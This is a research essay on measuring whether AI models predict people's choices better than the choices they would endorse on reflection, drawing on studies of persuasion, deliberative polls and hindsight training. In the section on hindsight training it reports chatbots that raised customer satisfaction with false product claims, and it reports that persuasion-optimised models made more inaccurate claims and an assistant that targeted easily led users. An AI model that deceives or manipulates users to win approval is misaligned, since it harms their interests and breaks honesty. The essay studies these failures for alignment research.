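- When users had apparently acted against their own values, their ratings were well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

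The low ratings in the second group are partly built into the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify that group. The contrast is still useful. A thumbs down can record regret if the user feels it before she rates the conversation, but if she sends the message, regrets it a week later and never comes back, her thumbs up stays on record. If she never discovers that a belief is false, asking her again later won't help unless someone also gives her the facts, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would.

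Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they could rarely see what happened afterwards, and they expect they missed many cases of harm. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People may give a thumbs up to a conversation about a breakup because they are grateful for the company, whatever they think of the advice.

To test whether training would encourage the risky replies, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite them, and selected the 360 most likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best answer. Having more answers to choose from didn't make its picks much riskier or much safer. This reward model therefore favoured risky replies less than users' raw ratings would suggest, but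 it didn't select against them. As with GPT-4o, this is evidence about the training target more than about a gap between predicting what people will do and what they would endorse, because nobody asked Claude which users would regret what they had done. Claude Opus 4.5 did recognise risky replies when the researchers gave it a definition of them, and over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's. A developer could therefore train against these replies without waiting for a model that can predict regret.

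### How much a model of the individual adds

The argument that a prediction gap helps manipulation starts from forecasts of what a person will do after each possible message. The worry is that a system could know someone well enough to find the argument that will work on her, though the best evidence so far on political persuasion suggests that knowing the individual makes a message little more persuasive.

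In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average.

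The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with this information and the participant's age, gender and politics, and used a reward model that took all of this into account. The table shows how much personalisation added, compared with other changes.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
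|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

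Personalisation added less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no version added more than a point. The reward model in the fourth row, by contrast, was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. The average gain was smaller, at 0.63 points, for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

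These results weaken the part of the manipulation argument that depends on a detailed model of one person, but they don't affect the gym example, because the gym's system sends everyone the same message. That requires only knowledge of what sells to people in general, and a reward model that predicts changes of mind provides much the same kind of knowledge.

Personal information might also matter more in other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were given some facts about each participant, but not what had persuaded her before. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, a person's past choices were a much better guide to her next ones than no information. A shopping assistant with years of someone's orders might learn more about how to sell to her than a chatbot can learn about her politics from her age and a paragraph giving her reasons. The assistant that Williams and colleagues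 trained learned to single out the 2% of users who were easily led, although those users were simulated.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. This kind of persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation, because people may well endorse a change of mind that new information brought about, as long as the information is true. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

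The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Some participants would presumably object if they learned how many of the claims were wrong, but the researchers did not ask them. When the researchers contacted some participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. This does not show that participants approved of the change in their opinions, because people can keep an opinion after forgetting the argument for it.

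Models have since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive. This makes it more important to know whether people would endorse the changes of mind that AI causes.

### Comparing AI's influence with deliberation

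A deliberative poll offers a standard for judging such changes, because it shows how opinions move when people have balanced information and time to argue. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared those shifts with the effects of talking to a chatbot. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, asked for their views on some of the proposals, and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model for about ten minutes, while the rest talked to it about travel.

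Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a discussion with a model as they had in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant both for the questions about chatbots and for those about American politics, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others. For example, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures.

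In the polls, deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations with models, the gap was essentially unchanged (+0.03). Views overall were slightly more spread out than before, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model may agree with each user more than a room full of opponents would, but they did not test this explanation.

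This study shows that models shaped partly by human ratings can still influence people in roughly the way that deliberation does. It doesn't show that systems optimised for approval are harmless, because its models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to win anyone over or earn a good rating. The study also compares only averages, so it can't show whether a particular person who changed her mind would have done the same after a weekend of briefings and debate.

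The models also didn't have to predict anyone's considered judgment. Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens poorly predicted what a real panel would conclude, but a model that can't forecast the result of a deliberation may still give a person the facts and arguments she would have heard in it. A large prediction gap would then matter less, because she would reach the judgment herself.

Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to score well on their benchmark. A model could move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by different means, such as pressure or one-sided facts, so a developer who rewarded models for matching the polls would reward the direction of the change regardless of its cause. A model might also sometimes have better information than the poll's participants did.

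## How the gap could be measured

To measure the gap, researchers need a model's forecasts of what people will choose and of what they will think of those choices after reflection. The experiment with news articles came closest to this, but its "ideal" ratings required little reflection.

### The same people and the same decisions

Suppose researchers offer each of 1,000 people either a free month of a video-streaming service or $10 in cash. A paired study could work like this:

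1. The researchers collect information about each person, such as an interview and some past choices, and give it to the model.
2. From that information alone, the model estimates how likely the person is to choose the streaming service and how likely she is to favour it after reflection. The researchers store both forecasts before anyone answers.
3. The person chooses. Two weeks later she chooses again, and a coin toss settles which choice counts.
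4. After the free month, she sees how many hours she watched, reads arguments for each option and takes a few days to think. She then says which option was better for her, and answers the same question again two weeks later.

Both questions have the same two options, so a guess is right half the time on each. The repeated answers show how consistent people are. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset behind the digital twins, suggests that repeating questions is practical on a large scale. After two weeks, 2,058 people answered 88 of its questions again under the same experimental conditions. But about 18% of the people who completed the first round did not complete the last, and those who stayed may have been more consistent.

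People who take the cash will have no viewing record to look back on. The researchers could show them how much similar people watched, but that would be weaker evidence than subscribers' own records.

With only one group, the researchers couldn't tell why people's later answers differed from their choices. They could instead assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | What happens before the later question | What the group is for |
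|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Choice, then information, arguments and time | Measuring considered judgments |
| Waiting | Choice, then time only | Finding how often people change their answers anyway |
| No first choice | Information, arguments and time, but no choice | Finding whether having chosen affects the judgment |
| AI assistant | The same as the reflection group, plus conversations with an assistant | Finding whether AI changes the judgment |

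### Scaling the two scores

The formula for scaling each accuracy is:

scaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (noise ceiling − chance)

The prediction gap is the scaled accuracy on choices minus the scaled accuracy on endorsement. In this invented example, the scaling reverses the result:

| | Choices | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy | 74% | 66% |
| Noise ceiling | 85% | 70% |
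| Scaled accuracy | 24/35 = 0.69 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

The model predicts what people choose eight points more accurately than what they endorse, but it comes closer to the best possible score on endorsement, so the prediction gap is −0.11.

The formula is a version of a measure that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) call completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Completeness is the improvement a theory makes on a naive rule, divided by the largest improvement possible. They point out that 55% accuracy would be impressive for predicting whether a share price will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. They found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best theory they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

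Dividing by the ceiling without subtracting chance can make a model look much better than it is. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins made from Twin-2K-500 were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of participants' consistency with themselves. If random answers would have scored 60% on the same questions, the scaled accuracy would be only about 0.54.

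The ceiling is also higher than the rate at which people repeat their answers. In the life-stories study, a repeat rate of 74% implied a ceiling of 85%. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the score of a typical human rater and that of an ideal model. For a yes-or-no question, if everyone is equally likely to slip and give an answer other than her settled view, and people repeat their answer with probability *a*, then:

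noise ceiling = ½ + ½√(2*a* − 1)

The ceilings of 85% and 70% in the example correspond to repeat rates of 74.5% and 58%. If researchers mistakenly used those rates as ceilings, the model would score 0.98 on choices and 2.00 on endorsement, twice the supposed maximum. Correlations need a similar correction. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that a correlation's ceiling is the square root of the measure's reliability.

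*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) notes that people's answers on two occasions differ partly because the people themselves have changed. If researchers treat these real changes as noise, they will set the ceiling too low and the model's score will be too high. This could affect considered judgments more than choices, because someone who has spent several days thinking about a question may keep thinking about it. A shorter interval between the two occasions would leave less time for change, but people would be more likely to remember their first answers.

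Small errors in the estimated ceilings can also change the result. If the true ceilings in the example were 83% and 72%, each two points away from its estimate, both scaled accuracies would be 0.73 and there would be no gap.

### Choosing the baseline

If 70% of people favour the streaming service, a model that always predicts it will be right 70% of the time without any information about individuals. Predicting the most common answer is therefore often a fairer baseline than guessing at random.

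The latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an interview study, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each of its 1,052 participants. For comparison, the table applies the formula to the study's averages for survey answers and for economic games played for real money. It uses participants' consistency as the ceiling, which makes the positive scores somewhat too high.

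| What the model knew, and the baseline | Survey answers | Choices in games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details, compared with random answers | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Demographic details, compared with the most common or average answer | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Interview and survey, compared with random answers | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Interview and survey, compared with the most common or average answer | 0.67 | −0.14 |

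With only demographic details, the model predicted people's choices slightly better than their survey answers. Adding an interview and a survey for each person greatly improved its predictions of survey answers but not of choices. So which of the two a model predicts better can depend on the information it has about people, as well as on the model itself. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored survey answers as right or wrong but scored choices in games by the size of the error, and because the surveys measured stated preferences rather than considered judgments.

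In the same study, a subset of 200 participants repeated 80% of their survey answers but only 53% of their choices in the games, so choices are not necessarily a steadier target for prediction.

### Scoring conflict items separately

Scaling doesn't solve the problem that choice and endorsement usually agree. Suppose a model forecasts people's choices in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, including 200 conflict items, where the person's choice differs from what they would endorse. It predicts 80% of choices correctly in both the conflict items and the rest, and repeats each forecast when asked what the person would endorse.

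| | 800 ordinary cases | 200 conflict items | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on choices | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct on endorsement | 640 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 680 (68%) |

A model that predicts only people's choices still scores 68% overall on endorsement. But it does far worse than chance on the conflict items, because every correct prediction of a choice there is a wrong prediction of endorsement.

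Researchers therefore need to score conflict items separately, without telling the model which ones they are. They should also report scores on the ordinary cases, because a model that always predicted people would reject their own choices would score 80% on the conflict items here but only 20% on the rest.

Conflict items are hard to identify because mistaken answers can look like real conflicts. If nobody's view ever changed but each answer had a 10% chance of being a slip, a person's choice and her later judgment would still differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, about 180 would wrongly appear to be conflict items.

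If the researchers count only cases in which someone makes the same choice twice and then gives the opposite judgment twice, the number of false conflict items falls from 180 to about 16. This rule would also discard about a third of real conflict items, and it works less well if people repeat a mistake because they remember their earlier answer. But the answers in the remaining cases are reliable enough for accuracy to be meaningful without scaling.

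The study also has to be large. An accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points with 200 conflict items and about 14 points with 50. Researchers could get more conflict items by choosing decisions that people often regret, but this would change the overall gap. A gap measured on late-night snacks, for example, would be a poor estimate of the gap for groceries in general. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same theory can be more or less complete depending on which experiments researchers choose.

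### What delayed judgments have shown so far

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested their browser extension with eight people over two weeks. It asked them to rate chatbots' replies on five-point scales. If an email later arrived that seemed to concern the same matter, the extension showed them the conversation and asked them to rate it again. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

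| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Most changes were unfavourable to the chatbots. Some followed new information. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it was no longer in force. Another raised their ratings after discussing a school project and then reading several papers.

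Only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.045. This is weak evidence, because five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. The study also had no group that rated the replies again without being prompted to reconsider. The second questionnaire asked whether participants would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias or changed expectations. They also didn't ask a model to predict the second ratings, so the study shows how to collect delayed judgments but doesn't measure a gap.

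Developers can also train models on later judgments. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. In a typical case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three televisions has it. Another language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and compares the chatbot's service with that of a second chatbot. In ordinary training, the simulated customer makes this comparison straight after the conversation, while in hindsight training it first learns whether the product meets the requirement.

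A chatbot can get a better immediate rating by raising a customer's hopes, for example with a false claim about a television's resolution. It gains much less if she rates the chatbot after finding out what she bought, because the claim doesn't change the television.

After Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers' average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases were worth −0.71 to them. A purchase counted as −1 if it lacked the required feature, and as up to 1 if it had the feature, depending on the price. Buying nothing counted as 0. After hindsight training, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the value was positive, at 0.18.

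Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant spoke to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
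| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differed between the chatbots, but the later ratings and the returns differed greatly. A paired study could use a similar choice to keep or return something, because people may take more care over a decision with consequences than over a rating. Still, this choice captures a narrow kind of endorsement, because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement and reflection meant learning one fact about the product. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so the study could not detect purchases they would have been glad to make.

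The experiment also measured how training affects a chatbot's behaviour, not how well a model predicts each kind of judgment. Researchers could measure the prediction gap more directly by training one reward model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then testing how well each predicts new ratings of the kind it was trained on.

Language models could also supply the later judgments in a paired study, much more cheaply than people. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real ones in ten scenarios, each with 30 participants, and it preferred the same store as the majority every time. But ten majority votes are a small test and hide disagreements among individuals. A simulated judge might also make the same mistakes as the model it was judging, and those errors would then look like successes.

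### Which conditions of reflection count

A later judgment depends on when researchers ask for it and what they tell people first. *Constructive Alignment* expresses its definition of reflective endorsement as a limit on dissatisfaction:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at time T, and D is how dissatisfied she is with those events, judged by those preferences. D is high if she would have preferred a readily available alternative. The tolerance, ε, is the most dissatisfaction that designers will accept.

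Before researchers can measure anything with this definition, they must choose T, find a way to measure D and decide which alternatives count as available. They also need a rule for cases in which her cravings, plans and values disagree. *Constructive Alignment* does not specify any of these.

Liang and colleagues prove that people's judgments become more accurate as they see more of the consequences, provided that distant consequences count for steadily less. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, people asked after ten days have yet to see up to 31% of the total value, and people asked after 50 days less than 1%. This assumption might suit a streaming subscription, but the consequences of a career change may not count for less over time.

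Whether people endorse a choice depends as much on what they learn about it as on when researchers ask. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, although a $770 model did too. She would probably endorse her purchase if she learned only that it had adjustable racks, but probably not if she also saw the $770 model.

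Researchers can test how much the briefing affects people's answers by assigning different briefings at random. A deliberative poll's balanced materials and opposing experts are a sensible starting point. If 70% of people favour the streaming service after one briefing and 50% after another, at least 20% would answer differently depending on the briefing. The researchers could tell the model which briefing each person will read, or include this variation when they estimate the ceiling. They should also word the choice and the later question alike. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, so a change of wording alone could create apparent conflict items.

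### Rationalised choices

People may endorse a choice because they made it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. This effect would leave fewer conflict items, where choice and endorsement differ, so a model that only predicted choices would seem good at predicting endorsement.

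The group that makes no first choice provides a check, but comparing its average with that of the group that chose first could be misleading. If people who chose the subscription came to like it more and people who chose the cash came to like the cash more, the two effects might cancel out. The researchers should therefore ask how strongly people favour each option and compare how much the answers vary in each group. If choosing strengthens people's preferences, the answers will vary more among those who chose first.

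The opposite error is also possible, because people may change an answer when the question suggests they should. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected some of their choices to fit even an absurd rule. Researchers could check for this by reminding only half the participants of their original choice, and by asking everyone which option was better instead of whether they had made a mistake.

Luck can distort the later judgment, as it can distort regret. In studies with lotteries, researchers can compare people who made the same choice but got different results. If the losers endorse the choice much less often than the winners, the judgments partly reflect the outcome.

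### AI influence on the later judgment

A model that talks to people can make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it predicts that everyone will favour the streaming service after reflection, when 60% would do so if left alone. If the model spends the month recommending good series, its accuracy on endorsement might rise from 60% to 80% without any improvement in its understanding of people.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes measuring such influence as the distance between people's average preferences with an AI system and those under a baseline. In this example, the distance is 20 points. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a system that teaches, a human tutor. Comparing averages would miss an assistant that persuaded equal numbers of people in opposite directions, so researchers should also check whether the forecasts work equally well with and without the assistant.

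The safest way to estimate the gap is to score forecasts only for the reflection group, which has no conversations with the assistant. AI will still influence this group, because many participants will use it in everyday life and researchers can hardly ask them to stop for months. But researchers can ask participants whether they discussed the decision with a chatbot, and analyse those cases separately.

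Some influence may be welcome, since an assistant can give people facts they need. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a system should at least not increase people's factual errors. In the streaming study, a short quiz on prices and viewing hours would help show whether the assistant had done so. If people who had used the assistant favoured the service more but knew less about what it cost, better information would be unlikely to explain their preference.

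### Missing knowledge or a badly worded question

A model might score low on predicting endorsement because it lacks information about people's considered judgments, or because the prompt didn't bring that information out. Researchers can begin by testing several prompts on data from a separate group of people, then using the best one for predicting choices and the best one for predicting endorsement. They should put equal effort into both prompts, or a gap may just reflect a better prompt for choices.

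A more specific test is to ask the model what the person would regard as a lapse before asking what she would endorse. In SimpleToM, a similar step improved models' predictions of behaviour. If the first question improved the model's predictions of what she would endorse, that would suggest the model had relevant knowledge but hadn't used it.

Fine-tuning can show how much accuracy prompting alone misses. When Park and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B each person's interview and survey, it predicted 69.0% of that person's other survey answers. After fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions, it predicted 75.2%. The fine-tuned model reached only 62.2% when given just demographic details, so it needed the interview and survey to reach the higher figure.

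An improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the information was already in the model, because fine-tuning also trains it on how people tend to answer those particular questions. If a few dozen considered judgments produced most of the gain, it would be more plausible that the information was already there. Researchers should also check that the forecasts vary between people. On the economic games, fine-tuning reduced the average error by making the model predict nearly the same choice for everyone.

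It is also possible that the information contains little about what a person would endorse, in which case no model could predict it well. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible forecast by grouping cases with identical information and finding the best single prediction for each group. This works when the information is a few simple facts, but no two people give the same two-hour interview. Researchers could instead ask human forecasters to predict both what people will do and what they would endorse from the same interviews. If the forecasters did much better than the model on endorsement, the interviews must contain useful information that the model did not use. If they did no better, the interviews might lack that information, or it might be too hard for people to find.
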